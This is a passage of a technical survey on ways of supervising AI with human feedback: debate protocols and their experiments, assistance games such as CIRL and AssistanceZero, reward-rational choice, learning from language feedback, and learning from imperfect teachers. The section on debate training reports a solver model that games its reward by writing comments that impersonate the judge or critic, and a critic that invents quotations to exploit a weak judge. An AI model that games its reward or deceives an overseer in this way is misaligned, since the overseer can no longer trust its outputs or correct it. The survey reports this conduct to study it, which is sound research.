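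The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. For primes up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to and would have lost.

Few questions divide this neatly, but Irving and colleagues expect ordinary arguments to narrow in a similar way. In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, instead of comparing everything about the two places.

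To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a fast algorithm H, which reads question q and the statements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and outputs 1 if Alice wins. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to any reply from Bob, and so on to the end of the debate. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debaters, the same judge can only answer questions in P, the problems that a fast algorithm can solve. Irving and colleagues compare this case to supervised learning. A judge who checks one system's answer can answer questions in NP, the problems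 whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than P or NP, though nobody has proved it.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Only experiments can show whether people are good enough judges.

### A judge who sees six pixels

In a first experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two programs had access to the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge then chose the digit it rated more likely of the two.

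With six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four, the judge's accuracy was 48.2 per cent on random pixels and 85.2 per cent after a debate. The rules helped the liar by counting an image as its win if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge, but hindered it by making it name its digit in advance. When any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest program's share fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

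This was a favourable test for debate. Neither program could lie about a pixel, and both chose their moves by searching through thousands of possible games with full access to the judge, so they needed no training that could go wrong. In many of the lies that still succeeded, a player passed off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8, probably because the players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player could not point to the gap where an 8 would have had a line.

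### Flaws that nobody can find

The theorem depends heavily on the debaters having unlimited computing power. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of x. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, so Bob knows that one of these claims is false. But to find out which one, he would have to factor x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Bob can only guess, and will almost certainly pick an interval about which Alice is right.

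Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and note that it also arose in earlier experiments. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids it by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which gives up the main advantage of a short debate. Their new protocol keeps the debate short:

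1. The *prover* breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* states how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and this continues until a person can judge what is left.

At each level, the estimator's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim above them. The prover wins the difference between this implied probability and the estimator's earlier one if it chose the right direction, and loses the difference if it didn't. At the last level, the person's judgement replaces the new probabilities.

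The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90 per cent. The prover picks one and says the figure is too low. If a person judges that subclaim next, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. An honest prover whose ten subclaims are all true would gain 0.1 every time.

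But the honest prover needs an argument that is *stable*. This means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, because ten small risks can add up. If the only argument the prover can find is unstable, it will lose even when it is right. (A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, after an error in the original main theorem.)

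The main equilibrium result covers a game with d levels of subclaims, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds as well as it can. At equilibrium, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This requires that the prover can answer every subclaim for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and that its argument is stable for all but the same fraction. Each player's payoff must also be less than ε/ρ^(d+1) below the best it could get.

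These conditions are demanding. If ρ is 4, d is 3 and ε is 1 per cent, the prover is right on more than 95 per cent of questions, provided that each condition fails on at most one question in 25,600 and each player is within 0.00004 of its best payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. The estimator's work is "comparable" to the prover's only in a theoretical sense, since the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

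### Do debates improve real verdicts?

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites earlier studies in which debates of one or two turns about a text did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that later work found debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were replaced by GPT-4. It also reports mostly negative results from a study in which language models debated about code before judges who couldn't program.

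Many of debate's better results come from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so part of the benefit may come from debaters finding and quoting the relevant passage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The researchers recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. About half of the participants in each experiment began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each, and then chose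 again. The table gives the share of correct choices. The models in the table judged the same kind of debates, but the researchers gave them no false beliefs.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
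| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, and so was Gemma's drop. People's accuracy changed little with consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. However, people in the consultancy group began ten points higher than those in the debate group, so the groups' final scores differ by less than the changes suggest. A score of 57.6 per cent is also not much better than a coin flip. Debate improved people's judgement more than most models', but the better models were still far more accurate than people, presumably because they already had a good deal of information about the topics.

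*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why debate helps some model judges and not others. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The study tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, debate made no measurable difference.

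In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit. In the complexity theorem, by contrast, more rounds make debate more powerful.

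### Training on the verdicts

Those experiments test whether a debate helps a judge. For debate to replace labels, the debaters must also improve by training on the judge's verdicts, without learning to fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters trained this way.

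Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further by measuring whether the trained model gave better answers. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved mathematics problems and played the critic. A weaker model voted eight times on whether each solution had the right final answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the share against it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

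Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap, and correct answers are still the better signal where they exist. The steady accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

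The critic did not become the honest opponent that Irving and colleagues had hoped for. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. Even a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to pick at the wording of the problem. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations. With that judge, a rebuttal from the solver improved decisions, though it had made no difference with the stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training will by default teach a player to exploit the judge. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge.

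### A goal that only one player knows

Assistance games remove the opponent. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, which describes what the person wants, and only the person knows θ. At each step t, both see the state s_t, the person takes action a^H_t and the robot takes action a^R_t. Together they try to maximise

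E[ Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ) ],

where γ is between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. The robot does better if it finds out what the person wants, and the person does better if the robot finds out, so teaching and learning can both pay off without a separate reward for either.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

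Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that they prefer staples, and it would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

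The person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, so the mixed pair is better than two staples when θ is above 41/92. The upper limit follows by symmetry. A person who ignored the robot would have no reason to make a mixed pair unless θ was exactly 0.5. A program that treats every human action as if it were chosen only for its immediate value therefore misinterprets the actions of people who are trying to teach it.

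If every θ is equally likely, teaching raises the expected total in this example only from 69 to about 69.3, because most people have a clear preference and would make the same choice anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the two players understand each other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If a person makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, then when θ is 0.35 the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, although 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies is no harder than solving a certain single-player decision problem, but that pair is the best only if both players can agree on it beforehand. They acknowledge that nobody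 can program the person to follow it.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose one for each wrong change.

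An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even improved versions built at most 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next action. It then searches through possible futures, as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does, to choose what to build. With the same simulated person, it built 27 per cent of the house.

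For the final version, the researchers chose a simulated person that both imitated human players and planned ahead, which they created using recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The simulated person needed 245 building actions alone, 179 with AssistanceZero, and 241 with an assistant that had learned by imitating an expert human helper.

Real people then built houses with each assistant. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human helper 4.0. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the person removed a block, it removed others at the same height.

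After training, the person doesn't have to label anything, because the assistant learns from what they build and break. But training still used right answers, since the program was given the plan of every practice house and learned to predict it. For a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as the hidden goals, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to a conversational assistant that can ask clarifying questions. In the tests, the assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user, since no assistant will have a perfect model of a real person.

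### From optimal play to a trained system

The theorems about debate and assistance describe players who have already found the best strategies, but training may not find them. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists this among its open problems. Its *Learning Theory* says that guarantees about an equilibrium hold only if training gets close enough to it, and asks whether learning theory could detect when a model is stuck at a local optimum.

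No-regret learning solves part of the problem. If both players in a zero-sum game are no-regret learners, the average of their strategies over time approaches an equilibrium, but their current strategies may keep changing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players can play each move a third of the time on average while cycling through the moves forever. This matters because developers release the current model, not an average of all the earlier ones. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle of this kind, in which debaters learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a liar. It is also far from clear that large neural networks are no-regret learners in such a game.

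Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by having solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other. Both improved at first, but the critic seemed to stop improving about 25 per cent of the way through training and the solver at about 40 per cent, with no clear cycling afterwards. That is encouraging, but players can also stop improving because training fails to find a better strategy.

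The proof for prover-estimator debate has a similar gap. It shows that a good enough estimator exists by constructing one from the correct answers, which aren't available for the questions debate is meant for. The estimator therefore has to be found through training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked, but this is reliable only if the estimator is playing well, because a dishonest prover could also score highly against a weak one.

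AssistanceZero keeps the simulated person fixed while the assistant learns, which avoids the problem of two players learning at once. How well the assistant works with real users then depends on how closely they resemble the simulated person.

Even a system that reaches the equilibrium can make serious mistakes. A guarantee that 95 per cent of answers are right allows a system to get every drug dose wrong, as long as fewer than 5 per cent of the questions are about doses. The guarantee also covers only questions from the same source as those in training. Developers can keep training the system while people use it, but as AISI notes, this limits only its average regret and doesn't rule out individual errors. If each of a thousand independent decisions has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent.

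AISI asks whether developers could restrict what a system can do in the remaining cases, or apply something like online training to candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Developers could also let the system decline when it is unsure. That could prevent some of the worst errors, but it would also remove the hardest questions from training, where the system most needs a person's judgement.

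## Which kind of feedback teaches most?

Each kind of feedback so far has come with its own mathematics, which makes it hard to compare a push on a robot's arm with a label or a named feature. Researchers have proposed two scales for comparing them. Reward-rational choice measures how much one signal reveals about what a person wants. A theory of learning from language feedback measures how many attempts a learner needs before it has enough information from the replies. The teacher's time matters too, since a signal that teaches twice as much but takes three times as long to give teaches less per minute.

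### Every signal as a choice

According to Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person who gives feedback picks one option from a set, and tends to pick the option that leads to better behaviour. To interpret a signal, a robot needs the set of options C and a *grounding* ψ, which translates each option c into a path for the robot. If r is the value the person gives to each path, the probability of choosing c is

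P(c | r, C) = exp( β · r(ψ(c)) ) / Σ_{c′ in C} exp( β · r(ψ(c′)) ).

The constant β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. The choice is random when β = 0, and the person always picks the best option when β is very high. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the values that would have made the person's choice likely.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup along a path with a total height of 12 and doesn't know whether the person wants the cup kept low. If the person does, a path's value is minus its total height. If the person doesn't care, every path is worth 0. The robot considers these two possibilities equally likely, and β is 1.

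In a comparison, the robot shows the person two paths, with heights of 9 and 12, and asks which is better. The options are already paths, so the grounding leaves them unchanged. A person who wants the cup low picks the lower path with probability e^(−9)/(e^(−9) + e^(−12)), or 0.95, and an indifferent person picks it with probability 0.5. If the person picks the lower path, the probability that they want the cup low rises from 50 to 66 per cent.

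To make a correction, the person pushes the robot's arm. The options are all the pushes they could have made, and the grounding spreads a brief push along the rest of the path, as Bajcsy and colleagues' robot did. Suppose there are seven options, including no push, which give heights from 9 to 15. If we ignore the effort of pushing, a person who wants the cup low chooses 9 with probability 0.63, and an indifferent person chooses it with probability 1/7. If the person pushes the path down to 9, the probability that they care about height rises to 82 per cent. The correction reveals more than the comparison because the person has passed over six alternatives instead of one.

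But the robot has to guess what those alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues point out that it may guess wrong. If the person was standing where they could only push down, there were four options and the figure should be 72 per cent. In a comparison, the robot knows the options because it chose them.

The same method extracts information from signals that seem to contain very little. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stop where it is rather than finish its path. Someone who says "Do not go into the water" has also chosen that instruction over others. A robot that never moves would obey it, but a person who wanted that would probably have said "Stay there". The kind of feedback can also be informative, because someone who switches the robot off has chosen not to give it a gentle push instead.

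If the signals are independent given the person's values, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. In the example, the comparison and the correction together raise the probability that the person cares about height to 89 per cent. Multiplying would overstate the evidence if the same misunderstanding caused both signals.

The robot can also choose which signal to ask for by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. The expected gain is 0.21 bits from the comparison and 0.33 bits from the correction. Jeon and colleagues note that the robot can also take the person's time into account. To gain the most information per minute, it should ask for the correction only if that takes less than about 1.6 times as long as the comparison.

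In the environments tested, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later. A likely reason is that a demonstration picks out one path from all the possible ones, while a comparison lets the robot ask about two paths it can't yet rank.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) seems to give a different answer. It proves that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about a person's values than either demonstrations or corrections. This is because a person can compare any two paths, even ones with different starting points, while a demonstration or a correction only relates paths that start in the same place. However, the result concerns what a teacher could convey by making every possible comparison. A person who demonstrates the best of 100 paths has in effect made 99 comparisons,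 and ranking all 100 could take 525 comparisons or more.

### Counting the attempts a learner needs

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that takes an action in each round and receives only a written reply. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees.

The learner starts with a set of *hypotheses*, each of which describes the problem in enough detail to determine the reward for every action. A *verifier* takes an action, the reply and a hypothesis, and returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the hypothesis conflicts with the reply. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the learner guesses heads and the reply is "match", the verifier can rule out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. If the reply had added that the coin favours tails, the verifier could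 have ruled out 0.5 as well. A hypothesis that hasn't been ruled out is consistent with the replies so far, but it may still be false.

Two hypotheses may fit every reply so far and still disagree about the reward for some untried action, so the learner may have more to find out. The *transfer eluder dimension* is the length of the longest possible sequence of such actions, with a small tolerance for what counts as fitting or disagreeing. If it is low, the learner needs only a few replies to work out the rewards.

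Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden solution of L steps, each with S options. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The table shows how the dimension grows for four kinds of reply. The third column gives the values of these growth orders at S = 10 and L = 5, ignoring constant factors. The last column gives the most mistakes a learner can make, counted directly, if it never repeats an option it has ruled out.

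| Reply to a wrong attempt | Order of growth | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Most mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| The position of the first wrong step | S·L | 50 | 45 |
| The right version of the first wrong step | L | 5 | 5 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options each, which makes 100,000 possible solutions. If the learner hears only "wrong", it rules out one of them. If it hears which step is wrong, it rules out one option for that step, and so every solution that uses that option. It then has the answer after at most nine mistakes at each step. If the feedback also includes the right version of the step, it needs at most one mistake per step.

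The big saving comes from the second kind of reply, which gives the position of the mistake without any right answers. It has only five possible values, so it can't convey much more than two bits, but it lets the learner work on each step separately. A reply of "right" or "wrong" could convey up to one bit, but here it conveys almost nothing because the learner already knows that its attempt is almost certainly wrong.

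A teacher who gives the right version of a wrong step is making a partial correction. The counts of 45 and 5 also hold if the teacher picks any wrong step instead of the first. However, the example assumes only one right solution. Many mathematical problems have several, and a step that is wrong for one proof may be right for another.

Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that predict different rewards, then, apart from a constant that rescales the verifier's output, the dimension for language feedback is no higher than the corresponding dimension for a learner that sees the rewards.

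### An algorithm that rules out hypotheses

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, does the following in each round:

1. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the replies about as well as the best one does.
2. If some action is the best one under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes the best action under it.

The third step makes the learner explore. If an optimistic hypothesis is right, the learner earns the reward; otherwise, the learner gets a reply that may rule the hypothesis out.

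After T rounds, the regret is at most of order

T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

apart from constants and further logarithmic factors. Here d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that differ in a way the verifier can detect. The average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's output is a squared error, the bound improves to order √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many.

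This bound can be very loose. When a teacher corrects the first wrong step of a five-step solution, d is at most 5 and the learner makes at most five mistakes. Even if all the constants and logarithms were 1, the bound would guarantee an average regret of 0.1 only after 250,000 rounds.

The theorem requires that the true hypothesis be among the candidates and that the learner be able to calculate each action's reward under any hypothesis. It also requires unbiased feedback, meaning that no other hypothesis fits the replies better on average than the true one. The theorem therefore still holds if the verifier occasionally misreads a reply, but systematic misreading could eliminate the true hypothesis.

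Xu and colleagues tested a practical version on the games Battleship and Minesweeper. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggested three hypotheses and an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. It had 20 turns in each game. In Battleship it had to sink three hidden ships, and the replies gave hits, misses and the type of ship. In Minesweeper each reply showed the partly revealed board. The researchers scored its play but did not show it the points.

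HELiX earned more reward than the same model suggesting one hypothesis and one action at a time. It also beat a version that skips the second step and so never checks whether the hypotheses agree on an action. Its advantage over the ordinary model was especially large in Minesweeper, where a player has to gather information. However, HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the ordinary model in both games, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The tests don't show which kind of feedback teaches most, because every method received the same replies.

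The researchers checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found that the model's suggestions included the true hypothesis in about 96 per cent of turns. This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover an algorithm that considers only three hypotheses at a time.

A high dimension also doesn't prove that a problem is hard, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every reply names the best action but gives no information about the rewards for the others. Those rewards could be anything, so the dimension can be infinite, and the regret bound then guarantees nothing. But the problem is trivial, because the learner can just take the action named in the reply. HELiX solves it after one reply because its second step only requires the hypotheses to agree on the best action.

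### Training on written critiques

HELiX uses replies while it works on a problem, but developers usually want a language model that gives a good answer the first time, before any criticism. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges methods for training on verbal feedback by how much of the feedback they keep. Some train the model on entire critiques, and others reduce each judgement to a single number. Training on entire critiques preserves the most information, but the model may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

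*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using critiques in training. In both, the model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again.

The first method trains the model to give the revised answer without having seen the critique. Write x for the problem, y′ for the revised answer and R for the reward. The update is the average of

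( R(x, y′) − b ) · ∇ log π(y′ | x),

where b is the average reward of the first attempts and the gradient ∇ gives the change in the model's weights that makes y′ more likely. Reinforcement learning for language models often subtracts the average reward of the answers it is training on, which here would be the revised ones. But if all the revised answers in a group are right, the difference is then zero and the model learns nothing. With groups of eight and revisions that are right 95 per cent of the time, this would happen in about two thirds of groups. Comparing revisions with first attempts avoids the problem.

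The second method trains the model to predict the critique from the problem and its own first attempt, alongside ordinary training on rewards. To predict the critique well, the model has to recognise what is wrong with its attempt. It can then criticise its own work when no outside critic is available.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, solved on the first attempt. "Critiques in the conversation" means that the model received a critique between its two attempts and trained on rewards for both, without either of the new methods.

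| Test | Before training | Rewards only | Critiques in the conversation | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
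| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

On two of the puzzles, showing the model critiques made almost no difference until it also trained on the revisions or the critiques themselves. Binary Matrix was an exception. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a difference of three percentage points is about one problem.

Critiques should help most when the model almost never succeeds by itself, because even a failed attempt can receive a useful critique. According to Song and colleagues' analysis, a model that solves a fraction p of problems needs on the order of 1/p attempts to estimate from rewards how it should change. For Binary Matrix before training, that is about 1,000 attempts.

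When the researchers also replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, learning from revisions worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, wrote the critiques, and some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. The experiment also doesn't show how well the methods would work with critiques from people.

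### Six signals in the same environments

Studies of different signals often use different tasks, but *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, such as walking robots and merging traffic. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave a value to a typical combination of situation and action, so it resembles a labelled feature. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained an agent to maximise the predicted reward.

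Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, which developers commonly use to train language models, often did no better than the alternatives. When the researchers added noise to the feedback, reward models trained on descriptions lost less of their accuracy than those trained on ratings and ordinary comparisons.

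This doesn't show that people should give descriptions. The simulated teacher grouped similar pairs of situations and actions, averaged each group and reported the group's average true reward. No person could do this for 10,000 groups, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect. The simulation also gave every method about the same number of pieces of feedback, regardless of how long each would take a person.

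Combining different kinds of feedback was not reliably better than using one. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback in one running task, but in a walking task it was no better than the average result for a single kind. Early tests suggested that combining only some kinds of feedback would work better than combining all six.

The study also found that a more accurate reward model didn't necessarily produce a better agent. In one environment, the models' predictions closely matched the true rewards, but the agents performed poorly. In another, agents trained on demonstrations did almost as well as an expert, even though the predicted rewards matched the true ones only weakly. How well a type of feedback teaches the reward is therefore only a partial measure of its usefulness for training an agent, such as a walking robot.

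### What feedback costs the teacher

Some early studies with people did measure time. In one, Druck and colleagues had people train a classifier to tell messages about IBM computers from messages about Macs. One minute of labelling words led to 80 per cent accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling whole messages led to only 77 per cent. Labelling words is faster because people don't have to read a whole message to judge each one.

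In a small timing study, Zaidan and colleagues found that marking rationales as well as labels roughly doubled the time spent on each document. A fair test would therefore have compared their 1,600 film reviews with rationales to about 3,200 reviews with only labels, which is more than their whole collection contained.

Each explanation in Liang and colleagues' image classifier was worth 13 to 30 labels. If a label takes three seconds, such an explanation saves time only if the expert can give it in less than 39 to 90 seconds. Experts who can already see how two gulls differ could do that, but it would be harder if they had to study the pictures first.

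The time people spend correcting an output matters less when they would correct it anyway, but checking a long output for errors may take longer than fixing them.

Different kinds of feedback also have different problems. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* gives the example of a robot that asks a person to rank two ways of gripping an object. If both are equally bad, the person may struggle to choose and has no way to show the robot a better grip. With ratings, Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations, so the same performance might get praise when the robot is a beginner and criticism a week later.

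In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list seven qualities of good feedback, including informativeness, precision, lack of bias and how easy the feedback is for a person to give.

In the example of the hidden five-step solution, the ranking can change when we count the teacher's time. Suppose the teacher needs one minute to check a step and five minutes to work out the correct step. If the learner starts with no knowledge, pointing out the first wrong step in each attempt could take 135 minutes, and correcting it could take 40. Writing out the whole solution takes 25. Saying only "wrong" could take more than 27 hours, even at one second per attempt. But if the learner has made a single mistake, at the third step, the teacher can find and correct it in eight minutes, while writing out the whole solution would still take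 25.

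## What happens to the guarantees when people give imperfect feedback?

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that feedback is correct and follows the rules the learner expects. Real feedback can fall short in four ways. Suppose a program is learning to tell horses from zebras:

- The teacher gives a wrong answer, for example by calling a horse a zebra.
- The teacher says something true but unhelpful, such as pointing out that the horse, unlike the zebra, is standing in the rain.
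- The teacher follows different rules from the ones the learner assumes. The learner may think the teacher always names the most important difference, when in fact they name the first one they notice.
- The feedback can't settle the question, however much of it arrives. If every zebra in the photographs has both stripes and an upright mane, and every horse has neither, no number of labels will show which feature matters.

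### Starting again after an error

In discriminative feature feedback, the teacher names a feature that separates the new example from the one the learner cited. A round is an *exception* if the teacher gives a wrong label or a feature that doesn't fit the target. Dasgupta and Sabato, who first studied such errors, suggest penguins and platypuses as exceptions because they break simple rules about animals.

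One exception can ruin the algorithm that is optimal with a perfect teacher, because a single wrong label can make it permanently rule out the true teacher. Bar Oz and colleagues solve this by restarting the learner. Suppose it makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, and the real teacher makes at most k exceptions. The learner counts its mistakes, and when it reaches d + 1 it forgets everything and starts again. A short argument limits the total:

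1. Any stretch with d + 1 mistakes contains at least one exception, because without exceptions the learner would have made at most d.
2. There are therefore at most k such stretches, with k(d + 1) mistakes between them.
3. The last, unfinished stretch adds at most d mistakes.

The learner makes at most k(d + 1) + d mistakes in total. With ten exceptions and d = 5, that is 65 mistakes. The learner needs the value of d but not of k. The argument doesn't use the features themselves, so Bar Oz and colleagues extend it to many other interactive protocols in which the learner can detect its own mistakes.

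Forgetting everything seems wasteful, and learners that use only labels can do much better. Their best bound is k plus a term of order √(kd) + d, where d is now the Littlestone dimension. For the same numbers, this is about 22 if we ignore constants. An extra wrong label adds little more than one mistake to this bound, while an extra exception adds d + 1 mistakes to the restart bound.

### A target hidden in pieces

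No method that works for every problem can do much better than restarting. For any d of at least 2, Bar Oz and colleagues construct a teacher class that can be learned with at most d mistakes when the teacher is perfect. With k exceptions, every learner makes at least (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes on average against the worst teacher. For k = 10 and d = 5, that is 43 mistakes.

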